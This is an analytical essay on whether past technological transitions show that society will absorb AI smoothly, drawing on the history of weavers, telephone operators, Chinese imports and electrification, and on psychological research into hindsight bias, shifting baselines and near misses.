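Crafts thinks wages rose slowly mainly because productivity did. Steam power made its largest contribution to British productivity growth in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly 100 years after James Watt patented his engine. Crafts concludes that economists who want a precedent for rapid labour-saving technology should look elsewhere. He was answering writers who use the Industrial Revolution as a warning about AI, but his objection applies equally to Altman, who uses it as a reassurance,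 because a technology that took so long to have its full effect can't show how quickly people adapt to a fast one.

National averages also hide what happened in particular trades. Handloom weavers did well at first, because spinning machines supplied them with plenty of yarn. According to Crafts, their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830, after the invention of the power loom. Prices fell too, but by much less. A man who took up weaving at 20 in 1805 would have seen the going rate fall by nearly three-quarters by the time he was 45. The number of weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Threshing machines took away many farm labourers' winter earnings, and labourers rioted between 1830 and 1832.

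### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Between 1920 and 1940, telephone companies converted exchanges serving over half of the national network to dial telephones, which let callers make their own connections. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the final changeover took only a few minutes.

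Cities converted at different times, which let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) isolate the effect on workers in *Answering the Call of Automation*. They used census records and family trees to find out what operators were doing ten years later, and compared these women with operators in cities that had not converted and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

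Operators whose city converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators a decade later, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those who still worked, conversion raised the chance of moving to a lower-paid occupation by about 10 points. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau on 78 operators who had lost their jobs. A year later 51 had work, 18 of them at the telephone company, but many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

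The next generation fared much better. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city converted, yet young women's overall employment rate did not fall. Those who might have become operators became typists, secretaries or waitresses instead. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that businesses found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The adjustment went less well in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

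Telephone automation hurt the women who already had the job and largely spared those who came after them. American payroll data since 2022 show the opposite pattern, with the jobs shortfall among young workers. So we can't predict from the telephone case which age group will be harmed, even when an economy adjusts well overall.

### Chinese imports

The surge of Chinese imports into the United States was a trade shock, but it affected factory workers in a similar way to a new technology, because in both cases someone had found a cheaper way to supply what their factories made. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015.

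According to *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), economists around 2000 generally did not expect imports to do lasting damage. They thought workers who lost their jobs could readily move to other regions, which would spread any losses thinly across low-skilled workers everywhere. A furniture worker in North Carolina whose factory had closed would then be little worse off than someone with similar skills in Houston.

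The same three economists, Autor, Dorn and Hanson, tested this in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) by comparing commuting zones (areas within which people live and work) that faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less. Import competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the harm persisted in 2019. Competition from China had lowered the share of people with a manufacturing job by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total decline. About 86% of that loss showed up as fewer people in work of any kind. The United States as a whole probably gained a little, partly through cheaper goods, but a substantial number of commuting zones appear to have become poorer.

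A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 and found that after 2010 the exposed areas more than regained the jobs they had lost. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education, retail and hospitality, and tended to pay less than factory work. They went largely to young adults who had been below working age when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and to immigrants taking their first American job. People who had worked in the factories were more likely to have left employment or taken lower-paid work and, contrary to the earlier consensus, less likely to have moved away.

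The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. If an area's population has grown, it can regain its jobs while a smaller share of its residents work. Autor and colleagues suggest that the older workers who stayed may have helped create the new jobs. As they retired, their federal pensions and health insurance brought in money that paid for local care.

Germany and Switzerland, which greatly increased their exports to China, lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States and Britain. This kind of shock can therefore do less damage where the same change creates demand for what local workers produce.

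### Electrification

Of the four transitions, electrification looks the smoothest. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025) reports that electricity supplied 10% of the power used in American manufacturing in 1900 and 80% in 1930. Older factories had a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electric motors, owners had to rearrange the building and the work in it, which is one reason the change took decades.

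Between 1905 and 1926, North Carolina manufacturers that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Their average wages rose too. But skilled workers gained more than unskilled ones, and labour's share of income fell.

Electricity took a long time to spread, but Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) found in *Powering Up Productivity* that labour productivity rose quickly where it arrived, contrary to the usual account of a long delay. Employment also grew in industries and counties with small firms. Where firms were large, productivity rose without job growth.

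Slow uptake probably eased the change, since factories converted at different times and never all needed different workers in the same year. But the evidence for this is indirect, because these studies measure factories and industries. They don't show what happened to individual workers, such as the 30-year-old operator whom Feigenbaum and Gross found out of work in the census.

The telephone network also converted to dial slowly. Dial service reached 32% of the telephones in AT&T's Bell system by 1930, 60% by 1940, and all of them only in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the links between operators' work and nearly everything else the company did. Spreading the conversions over 60 years meant that few women lost their jobs in any one year, so fewer competed for the same vacancies. But each exchange converted in a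 single day, so an individual operator did not have 60 years to adjust.

### What observers would have concluded at the time

How smooth each transition seems depends heavily on when it is judged. The table gives what a reasonable person might have concluded at three points in time, though the entries for electrification involve some guesswork.

| Transition | Near the start | Midway | Long afterwards |
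|---|---|---|---|
| British industrialization | 1790s: wages are keeping up with output, and weavers are doing well | 1840s: output is far higher, wages have lagged, and handloom weaving is collapsing | 1900: real wages have more than doubled since 1840 |
| Telephone exchanges | 1920: switchboard work is a dependable job for young women | 1930s: the jobs have gone and nothing will replace them | Late twentieth century: later generations of women found other work |
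| Chinese imports | 2000: workers who lose their jobs will soon find others | 2010: factory towns have lost jobs and not replaced them | 2019: the jobs are back, mostly with different people in them (a century has not yet passed) |
| Electrification | 1900: electricity supplies a tenth of factory power and has changed little | About 1915: electrified factories pay more, especially to skilled workers | 2000: almost everyone is better off |

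People living through earlier technological changes were often too pessimistic about what would follow. Allen notes that David Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx all wrongly expected real wages to stay flat as capitalism developed. In the working-paper version of their telephone study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) observe that people in the 1920s and 1930s feared young women had permanently lost job opportunities, but other jobs grew to replace them. These errors are a good reason to discount predictions of permanent unemployment.

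But people judging early could be too optimistic. Handloom weavers had their best year in 1805, twenty years after Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom. Anyone who argued that year that weaving had absorbed mechanization would have had two decades of evidence, but would have been proved wrong within those weavers' working lives. AI may follow a different course, but four calm years after a technology's arrival are compatible with either lasting stability or later disruption.

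### A century and a working life

Schlott appeals to history to show that technology makes lives better, and averages over a century or more support that claim. By 1900 the average British worker could buy more than twice as much as in 1840, and living standards in industrial countries have risen enormously since. Even the bleak decades were better than they look in isolation. Britain's population was growing so fast that, by Crafts's estimate, real wages would have fallen by about 25% by 1820 under the earlier economy. Instead, they rose slightly. Lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846 as new kinds of work appeared. Mass unemployment came in slumps, most severely in the 1930s, but it never became permanent.

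Those averages compare different people. Almost nobody alive in 1900 had been an adult in 1830, so society could be far better off even if none of the improvement reached the earlier generation. In Allen's series, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before the average real wage began to rise, whereas someone who started in 1860 saw it nearly double over the next 40 years. The recovery in the other cases also came from new people replacing earlier ones. Young women's employment held up because new women entered other occupations, and the American factory towns recovered mainly through workers who had never had the factory jobs.

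In every case old enough to judge, society adapted in the long run, in the sense that the economy again had work and rising incomes for whoever was alive by then. But the workers whose skills lost their value did not always find a comparable life in the years they had left. Handloom weavers and many American factory workers largely did not, and neither did a minority of telephone operators, especially the older ones.

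This record supports the weak version of the argument from past absorption. If permanently losing one's livelihood is a serious harm, the record is also evidence against the strong version, which says that societies adapt in time to prevent such harm. Over two centuries, the later gains very probably justified the losses, but that doesn't mean people adapted in time to avoid them.

### If the same change took only a few years

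An occupation that declines slowly can shrink through retirement. Suppose careers last 40 years, workers' ages are evenly spread and nobody new joins. Then about *T*/40 of the workers retire within *T* years. If a share *s* of the jobs disappears in that time, at least *s* − *T*/40 of the workers have to leave before retirement.

About 82% of handloom weavers' jobs disappeared between 1820 and 1850. Over 30 years, retirement could have accounted for 75 percentage points of that decline, leaving about 17,000 weavers to find other work. Had the same decline taken five years, retirement would have covered only 12.5 points, and about 167,000 weavers, roughly ten times as many, would have had to find other work. The actual decline was harsher than the 30-year calculation implies, because weavers who kept their jobs had to accept much lower pay.

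Telephone operators had the advantage of high turnover. Up to 40% of them left each year for ordinary reasons, so a company that stopped hiring two or three years before a conversion could have lost most of the staff it no longer needed without dismissing anyone. Few skilled occupations have such high turnover. Accountants or engineers who have trained for years and expect to stay would be in a position closer to the weavers'.

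Faster change would also weaken the main form of adjustment in the telephone and Chinese import cases, young people choosing different first jobs. That adjustment takes time, because only a few new age groups enter the labour market in five years. It also requires another occupation to be growing. Dial telephones automated connecting calls but not typing letters, so women who would otherwise have worked a switchboard could become secretaries. An AI system that became able to do several office jobs at about the same time would leave young people fewer alternatives.

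Faster change would also bring the gains sooner, which favours the optimists. If slow productivity growth held back British wages, as Crafts argues, faster growth might have raised them within one working life. Altman expects AI to make the world richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never have afforded before. The Chinese import surge is a discouraging precedent, because although the United States gained overall, government payments replaced very little of the income that exposed areas lost. Those national gains were small, though, and AI could produce far larger ones. Governments would have to design and pass laws within the same few years to share them with the workers who lost their jobs.

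## How does hindsight make past transitions look smoother?

People today know how the power loom and the dial telephone turned out, but the weavers and telephone operators of the time did not, and neither did the teachers who first met ChatGPT in the winter of 2022. People who know an outcome tend to see it as more likely, or more foreseeable, than it seemed beforehand, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Most people check premise 2 of the argument from past absorption against their memories or a history they once read, so this bias could make past transitions look smoother than they were.

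*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews the research and describes three components of the bias. People may misremember their earlier judgement as closer to what happened ("I said it would happen"), come to see the outcome as inevitable ("it had to happen"), or believe that they personally foresaw it ("I knew it would happen").

Suppose that in January 2023 a lecturer gave chat assistants an even chance of making her department's degrees worthless within three years. In 2026 the degrees still have value. She may now remember having put the chance at one in five, believe that universities were always going to find an answer, and think that she saw this coming. She could also make one of these mistakes without the others. According to Roese and Vohs, the distorted recall comes mainly from ordinary failures of memory, while the sense of inevitability comes from having a good explanation.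 Believing that one foresaw the outcome depends more on how easily the explanation comes to mind and on the wish to think well of oneself.

The sense of inevitability does the most to make the argument from past absorption persuasive. It leads people from believing that society coped to believing that society was bound to cope, which is very close to the argument's unstated assumption that society absorbed past AI advances because society is adaptable.

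It can be reasonable to revise an estimate of how likely an event was after it happens. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn containing red and blue balls in unknown proportions. If the first four draws are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue, that is a good reason to think blue was somewhat more likely all along. Similarly, the 2024 elections are a good reason to worry less about fabricated media. Hindsight bias is any revision beyond what the evidence justifies, together with people's belief that they had known the outcome from the start.

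### The 1975 experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that paper, describes how Israeli students read 150-word passages about real but obscure events and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One passage covered the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal and gave reasons to expect either side to win. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the campaign had ended, but each group was given a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

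Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The reported outcome received a higher average probability in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The less likely an outcome had seemed, the more reading that it had happened raised the estimate.

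Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won treated this detail as part of the explanation for the victory. They rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students who were given no ending.

Fischhoff's second experiment makes it less likely that the earlier students were learning something about colonial wars from the ending. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students who had been told an ending guessed the answers of other students who had not. They gave the reported outcome a probability 8.7 points higher than students who made the same guesses without an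 ending.

In the third experiment, Fischhoff's students credited earlier observers with some of their own hindsight. Kitson quoted newspapers of the 1940s that called the first computers a "controlled monster". A modern reader finds this funny because computers never took control, but the journalists didn't know how things would turn out. If readers make the same mistake as Fischhoff's students, they will think the people who gave warnings more foolish than they were.

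Nobody in these experiments had lived through the Gurkha campaign, so the bias doesn't depend on personal memory. It can affect someone who knows the Industrial Revolution only from a textbook. Textbooks may make it worse, since Roese and Vohs report that a better story produces more hindsight bias. "Machines caused hardship, and then everyone grew richer" is a good story, but it leaves out the handloom weavers who died before wages rose.

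### Remembering one's own predictions

In early 1972, shortly before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later surprised the same students by asking them to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. Finally, the students said which events they thought had happened.

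For events that they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The students' original forecasts had been wrong about many unlikely events. As far as they knew, about 10% of the events they had given no chance of happening did happen. But very few of the events that they remembered rating below 30% had happened.

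Fischhoff and Beyth worried that misremembering predictions could lead to worse decisions later. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance, but remembers giving it 50%, may resolve to prepare for future events that look 50% likely. That person will again be unprepared for an event that looks only 30% likely.

The result was much weaker for events that did not happen. Only about 57% of students remembered giving those events lower probabilities than they had, which is not reliably different from chance. This makes the study harder to apply to AI, because the main fact about the arrival of chat assistants is a crisis that did not happen. Part of the reason for the weaker result may be that students had given many of the non-events a low probability, which left little room to remember a lower one. For non-events they had thought likely, students did tend to remember giving lower probabilities than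 they had. By the straight line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data, a student who had given such an event an 80% chance would typically remember having given it about 57%.

By that estimate, someone who strongly expected an AI crisis in 2023 may now remember being only mildly worried, while someone who thought a crisis unlikely probably remembers that view fairly well.

### How well the findings have held up

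Psychologists usually report the size of such effects as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. With a *d* of 0.6, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73% of those who don't. That share falls to about 54% with a *d* of 0.1. In a meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), the average *d* for hindsight bias was roughly 0.4.

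Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants and found an average *d* of 0.60. The other two attempts failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. The pooled *d* for all their comparisons was 0.12. The other failed attempt, by Pinto (2024), may belong to the same project, since its design and description are so similar.

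*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found the effect among 90 participants, mostly students in Heidelberg, but also that people could undo it. Participants who knew the outcome of a scenario rated that outcome 59% likely on average. When the researchers showed them the scenario again without the outcome and asked them not to use what they knew, the average fell to 49%, almost the same as for people who had never seen the outcome. Two weeks later, participants' judgements followed whichever answer they had given last, biased or unbiased.

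People can still recall their earlier view if something prompts them to, at least in the first few minutes after they learn what happened. But somebody who has spent three years telling friends that the fuss about ChatGPT was overblown has been practising the biased answer, and may end up remembering only that.

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias does not discernibly reduce it, but helping them reconstruct their past perspective might. Blank and colleagues, whom Rubin quotes, concluded that "the generality of the hindsight bias phenomenon has been overestimated". The effect seems real but moderate, and it varies with the people and the task. It is big enough to skew a casual impression of how AI's arrival went, but far too small to make people forget a catastrophe.

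### Shifting baselines

Hindsight bias distorts judgements about what people expected. A *shifting baseline* changes what people count as normal, so they stop noticing what has changed.

The clearest measurement of how people get used to change comes from research on the weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts and local temperature records to track how much people in each American county talked about the weather each week. Unusual temperatures drew less comment where people had experienced them in recent years. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier, so temperatures that were extraordinary by older standards could become unremarkable within a few years.

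The researchers also measured the mood of the posts. If people had adjusted to extreme temperatures, for instance by buying air conditioners or changing their working hours, the extremes should have worsened their mood less than before. Over time, people commented less on extreme temperatures, but the posts showed no improvement in the bad mood that came with them. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and the mood of a short post is a crude measure, but the study shows that a society can stop remarking on a change that still harms it.

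AI milestones seem to become less surprising in much the same way. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in November 2025, chess was a symbol of thinking itself until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the achievement "barely made the news", though the article suggests that someone who saw the same system in the 1990s might have panicked.

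OpenAI used the same event as evidence that the world absorbs AI calmly, but the calm could also be explained by a shifting baseline. By 2025 people had been talking to chat assistants for more than two years, so one that could pass for human was only slightly better than the previous year's. The lack of excitement shows that each advance felt small to people who were used to the last one, but not how much had changed since 2020 or whether anyone was ready for it.

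### Memories of the pandemic

Laboratory studies of hindsight use obscure wars and presidential visits, but COVID-19 let psychologists study how whole populations remember a frightening period they went through together. *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies with 10,776 people in 11 countries. For some German participants, the researchers could compare answers given earlier in the pandemic with what the same people later remembered answering.

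People's memories of the risk they had felt, their trust in institutions and their protective behaviour depended strongly on what they thought at the time of remembering. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that, among people with strong feelings about vaccination, the unvaccinated tended to remember rating their own risk lower than they had, while the vaccinated tended to remember rating it higher. Sprengholz and colleagues found that neither telling participants about common memory errors nor offering small payments for accuracy helped, though large payments helped somewhat.

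If memories of AI's arrival follow the same pattern, people who now like AI will remember having worried less in 2023 than they did, and people who now dislike it will remember having worried more. The average memory across society might then be about right, even though hardly anyone remembered their own worry accurately. Hindsight would smooth the past most for the people most inclined to argue from past absorption. They would sincerely cite as evidence a memory that their present opinion had partly shaped.

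These distortions may also affect how people respond to later warnings. People who remember the last warning as exaggerated are less likely to act on the next one. In the pandemic studies, Sprengholz and colleagues found that biased recall was associated with people's views of past policy and with their willingness to follow rules in a future pandemic.

### "Flat going backwards"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He asked readers to compare how a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years had actually been like. He concluded that the coming changes would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

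The remark about the curve is mathematically correct. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every year and stands at 100 today. Five years ago it was about 3, and in five years it will be 3,200. On a chart of all ten years, the line looks nearly flat until today and nearly vertical afterward. A ten-year chart centered on a date five years earlier or later would have the same shape.

An exponential curve looks flat behind the observer whether the people on it were thriving or in misery, so the flatness can't show that the past was easy. The curve's smoothness also doesn't show how hard the next stretch will be. If the difficulty for institutions depends on the *ratio* between one year's systems and the next, each doubling is about as hard as the last, and past experience is a fair guide. If it depends on the absolute size of the change, the next doubling will be harder than all the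 earlier ones put together.

Altman's comparison with 2020 is about how change feels, and here memory matters. Let *F* be how disruptive people expected a change to be, *E* how disruptive it was when it came, and *M* how disruptive they remember it as having been. Anyone who contrasts old fears with a calm memory is looking at *F* − *M*. That gap has two parts:

*F* − *M* = (*F* − *E*) + (*E* − *M*)

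The first part is how far the fears exceeded the reality. It supports Altman's view, since people who overestimated the last disruption may well be overestimating the next. The second part is how much of the disruption people have since forgotten, which isn't evidence about the next one. People who rely only on memory can't tell the two parts apart. They may even get *F* wrong, because hindsight also affects the memory of old fears.

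Universities show how the second part could grow. In early 2023, many lecturers feared that they would no longer be able to tell what their students knew. That fear became hard to take seriously once supervised exams offered a way to find out. By the Nixon study's estimate, the lecturers who had felt it most strongly would remember it as much milder than it was.

Next, people forget how much effort the change took. Staff rewrote assessments, booked exam halls and learned to mark handwriting again. By the third year these were ordinary duties, and a student who starts a degree in 2026 has never known anything else. Staff and students no longer think of the exam hall as a burden created by AI, just as Twitter users stopped remarking on the heat.

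Last, people forget the other ways things could have gone. Employers might have stopped trusting recent degrees, or the rich universities might have found a remedy that the poor ones could not afford. Fischhoff compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. Forgetting these alternatives also makes it hard for people to see whether they were lucky, which researchers have studied in experiments on near misses.

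After these losses, lecturers remember only that students got ChatGPT and universities carried on. No study has followed their memories through these stages, so the sequence is inferred from experiments on other subjects. If it is right, forgetting the effort weakens the optimists' case as well as the pessimists'. People who remember that universities coped, but not that thousands of people worked to make it happen, lose their best evidence of adaptability and may also expect the next problem to be solved without such work.

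### Ignoring, getting used to, adapting

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply on his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz disputed Altman's remark that most people are "pretty used to" AI. He argued that people are busy, so they have got used to AI mainly by "finding ways to mostly ignore it". They pick up a few easy uses, he wrote, take those for granted and never discover how much more the systems can do. Even Mowshowitz, who follows AI for a living, had not found time to work out what OpenAI's o3 model could do for him.

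He used the same idea to explain why AI had brought so few scams, deepfakes and cyberattacks by mid-2025, and so few large gains in productivity. He thought most people had not learned what was possible, or had not got round to doing it. If so, the calm was partly due to people not making full use of existing models, and it could end once more of them did, even if no new model appeared.

His reply dates from June 2025, and people have since had more than a year to learn. But it shows that "used to it" can describe three different situations, each of which feels calm to the people in it.

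| Situation | What has happened | Example | What a much stronger system would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | People don't use or meet most of what the technology can do | An office where staff use a chat assistant only to tidy up emails | Possibly cause the first real shock |
| No longer noticing | The technology affects people, but they have stopped remarking on it | A university where nobody discusses AI-written essays and markers still miss most of them | Add to a harm that is already there |
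| Having adapted | People have changed a rule, skill or defence, and the harm is smaller as a result | A university that examines students under supervision | Test whether the new defence is strong enough |

Moore and colleagues could tell the last two situations apart because they measured comment and distress separately. For AI, the equivalent is to measure the problem itself rather than how much people talk about it, as the University of Reading did with its invented students. A drop in newspaper stories about cheating might only reflect editors' loss of interest.

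Mowshowitz had another objection to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He accepted that they can adapt to many changes, but said that some changes kill people or take away what they need to live. He also doubted that people could adapt to competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. Evidence about memory can't settle this objection, because it concerns the future. But the objection does explain why the record of past adaptation looks good in hindsight, since the people who could testify against it are often dead or have left the occupation that is said to have adapted.

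### Fears that were too dark

The first part of the gap, *F* − *E*, may also be large. In *Immune neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) reported six studies of how people expect to feel, and how they do feel, after bad events such as the end of a romance, an election defeat or the refusal of a permanent university post. Junior academics expected that a refusal would make them much less happy for years, but former junior academics who had been refused were not reliably less happy than those who had got the post.

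The psychologists attribute this to people's "psychological immune system", a set of habits for making the best of things, such as finding reasons why the lost job would not have suited them. People use these habits without noticing, so they leave them out of their forecasts. One study tested this by rejecting students for a job. Some believed that a single person had made the decision, which was easy to dismiss as poor judgement, and others believed that a whole panel had agreed. Ten minutes later, the first group felt better than the second. Students who only predicted their feelings had not expected it to matter who made the decision.

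This is good evidence for the optimists. If people routinely overestimate how long bad news will hurt, surveys that record dread of AI will overstate how unhappy it will make people. Some of the fear in 2023 was probably exaggerated in this way. A translator who believed that losing her clients would ruin her life may have found two years later that it hadn't.

But immune neglect concerns feelings, and people can come to terms with a serious harm that society failed to prevent. The translator may be content and still earn half of what she used to. Unemployment also seems to be one of the things people recover from least. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives and on average recovered only partly, even after they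 had found work again. The comforting results from romances and elections may therefore not fully apply to job loss, which is among the harms that people most fear from AI.

People may overestimate how bad a change will feel and later remember it as milder for the same reason. In Gilbert's election study, which followed voters in Texas in 1994, supporters of the losing candidate were less unhappy a month later than they had predicted, and they had warmed to the winner more than they expected. They coped partly by changing their opinion of what had happened, which made their forecasts turn out too pessimistic and the defeat look better in retrospect. If people cope with AI in the same way, they will sincerely report that they are fine, but their reports will be unreliable evidence of how much it harmed them.

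### When the outcome is bad

Hindsight makes whatever happened look likely, which doesn't always make the past look better. People may decide that a bad outcome was inevitable. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* (Li, Guo and Hwang, 2025) summarizes work by Orit Tykocinski on this effect, which she calls retroactive pessimism. In one study, voters who were disappointed by an election result considered it more likely in retrospect than pleased voters did. A failure is easier to accept if people believe nobody could have avoided it.

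People who might be to blame for a bad outcome tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, describe this reaction but note that the evidence for the motives behind it is mixed. They also cite a study of redundancies at a factory, in which laid-off workers showed less hindsight bias than colleagues who kept their jobs or people in the surrounding community. If the same holds for AI, the people who lose work to it will remember the shock, while those who keep their jobs, usually a much larger group, will say the change was easy to predict.

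Courts can make the opposite error of expecting too much foresight. In 2009 an earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila (Bernstein et al., 2016). Three years later a court sentenced six scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. Knowing about the earthquake probably made the danger seem plainer to the first court than it could have been to anyone six days before it struck.

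The record of chat assistants also includes bad outcomes. After the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, it seems obvious that companies should have kept children away from them, but few commentators said so in 2022. Anyone who judges the companies by what is obvious now will overestimate how easily society can spot such a harm in advance. This error also favours the argument from past absorption, because it implies that better-run companies will foresee the next harm. If this one was hard to foresee, the next may also come as a surprise.

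### From individuals to a society

Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals, many of them students, who judged single events with clear endings over periods of minutes or months. Chat assistants arrived over four years, in many countries, and people disagree about the outcome. Applying the findings to a society's memory of AI is therefore an inference. Researchers could test it directly by asking people who recorded their expectations of AI in early 2023 to recall them now.

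A society may be less prone to hindsight bias than an individual, because it has archives and historians can read what people wrote before they knew the outcome. That is how Feigenbaum and Gross know that people in the 1930s feared young women had lost their prospects for good. Strong surprise, which many people remember feeling about ChatGPT, may also protect people's memories. *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias* describes how surprise can reduce or even reverse the bias, because people who recall being astonished infer that they can't have expected what happened.

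Most people learn history from stories rather than archives, and those stories usually leave out the things that nearly happened. People who say that society absorbed AI are also treating an unfinished transition as if they knew its outcome, because they are judging by how things stand in late 2026.

People can recover some of the uncertainty that hindsight hides by asking whether the opposite outcome would have surprised them, a method suggested in a chapter that the CIA (1999) published for its analysts. For AI, they could ask whether they would have been surprised in February 2023 to hear that most schools would still be banning chat assistants in 2026, or that a fabricated video had decided a national election. Someone who would have found both reports believable then did not know that things would go smoothly. Optimists can ask the same question of people who now say that the harm to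 teenagers was obvious from the start.

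## When does avoiding disaster show resilience, and when luck?

A driver who runs a red light can get home as safely as one who stops, so getting home safely doesn't show which of them drove well. If another car crossed the junction a second before the first driver did, that driver had a *near miss*, an event that could have ended in disaster but didn't, partly by chance.

Institutions pose the same problem. Disaster follows when a threat is more severe than their defences can withstand, so avoiding disaster shows only that the threat stayed within that limit on that occasion. This can happen because the defences were strong, which is resilience, or because the threat happened to be mild, which is luck. To tell them apart, people need evidence such as how severe the threat was and how much the defences had in reserve. Similarly, an engineer judging a bridge's strength learns more from the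 heaviest lorry that has crossed it than from the number of years it has stood.

The argument from past absorption infers a claim about *C* from the absence of disaster, so it depends on distinguishing resilience from luck. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this even when they can plainly see the luck.

### Experiments on near misses

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager who had launched an uncrewed spacecraft after skipping some checks. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, a design flaw caused a fault after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the same fault ended the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free success,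 and clearly lower after the failure.

The manager made the same decisions each time. The near miss exposed the same flaw as the failure, so an organisation could have learned as much from either. But participants grouped the near miss with the success because it ended well.

In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had people operate a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could fail if they drove it in bad conditions. Everyone saw the same data on wheel failures, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses took more risks. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure, but the same odds seemed to feel less dangerous to them.

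Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found the same pattern in household decisions. In their first study, people who had information about a near miss with flooding were less likely to buy flood insurance than people who did not. This held for members of the public and for people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. Some people who had been through a near miss chose no insurance at all, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011). In the second study, people who had earlier escaped harm by chance were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

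Relaxing after a narrow escape can be sensible, since a house that has come through several storms is probably sturdier than average. To account for this, Dillon and colleagues told participants in the evacuation study how likely damage was, and varied the figure. Near-miss information still had a strong effect, though anyone who believed the stated probability had nothing more to learn from the earlier escape. Some participants may have trusted the escape more than the number. The researchers concluded that people mistake good luck for a sign of resilience. The same mistake would undermine the argument that society will adapt to faster AI advances because it absorbed past ones smoothly.

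However, people may behave differently in a real evacuation than in a hypothetical one. In July 1996, Hurricane Bertha prompted evacuations in South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran approached the same coast two months later. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether people who had left needlessly for Bertha stayed home for Fran, and found that the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions. Dillon acknowledges this finding in *Close encounters*. Near misses evidently make people complacent in some cases but not in others.

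### "Did not occur" and "almost happened"

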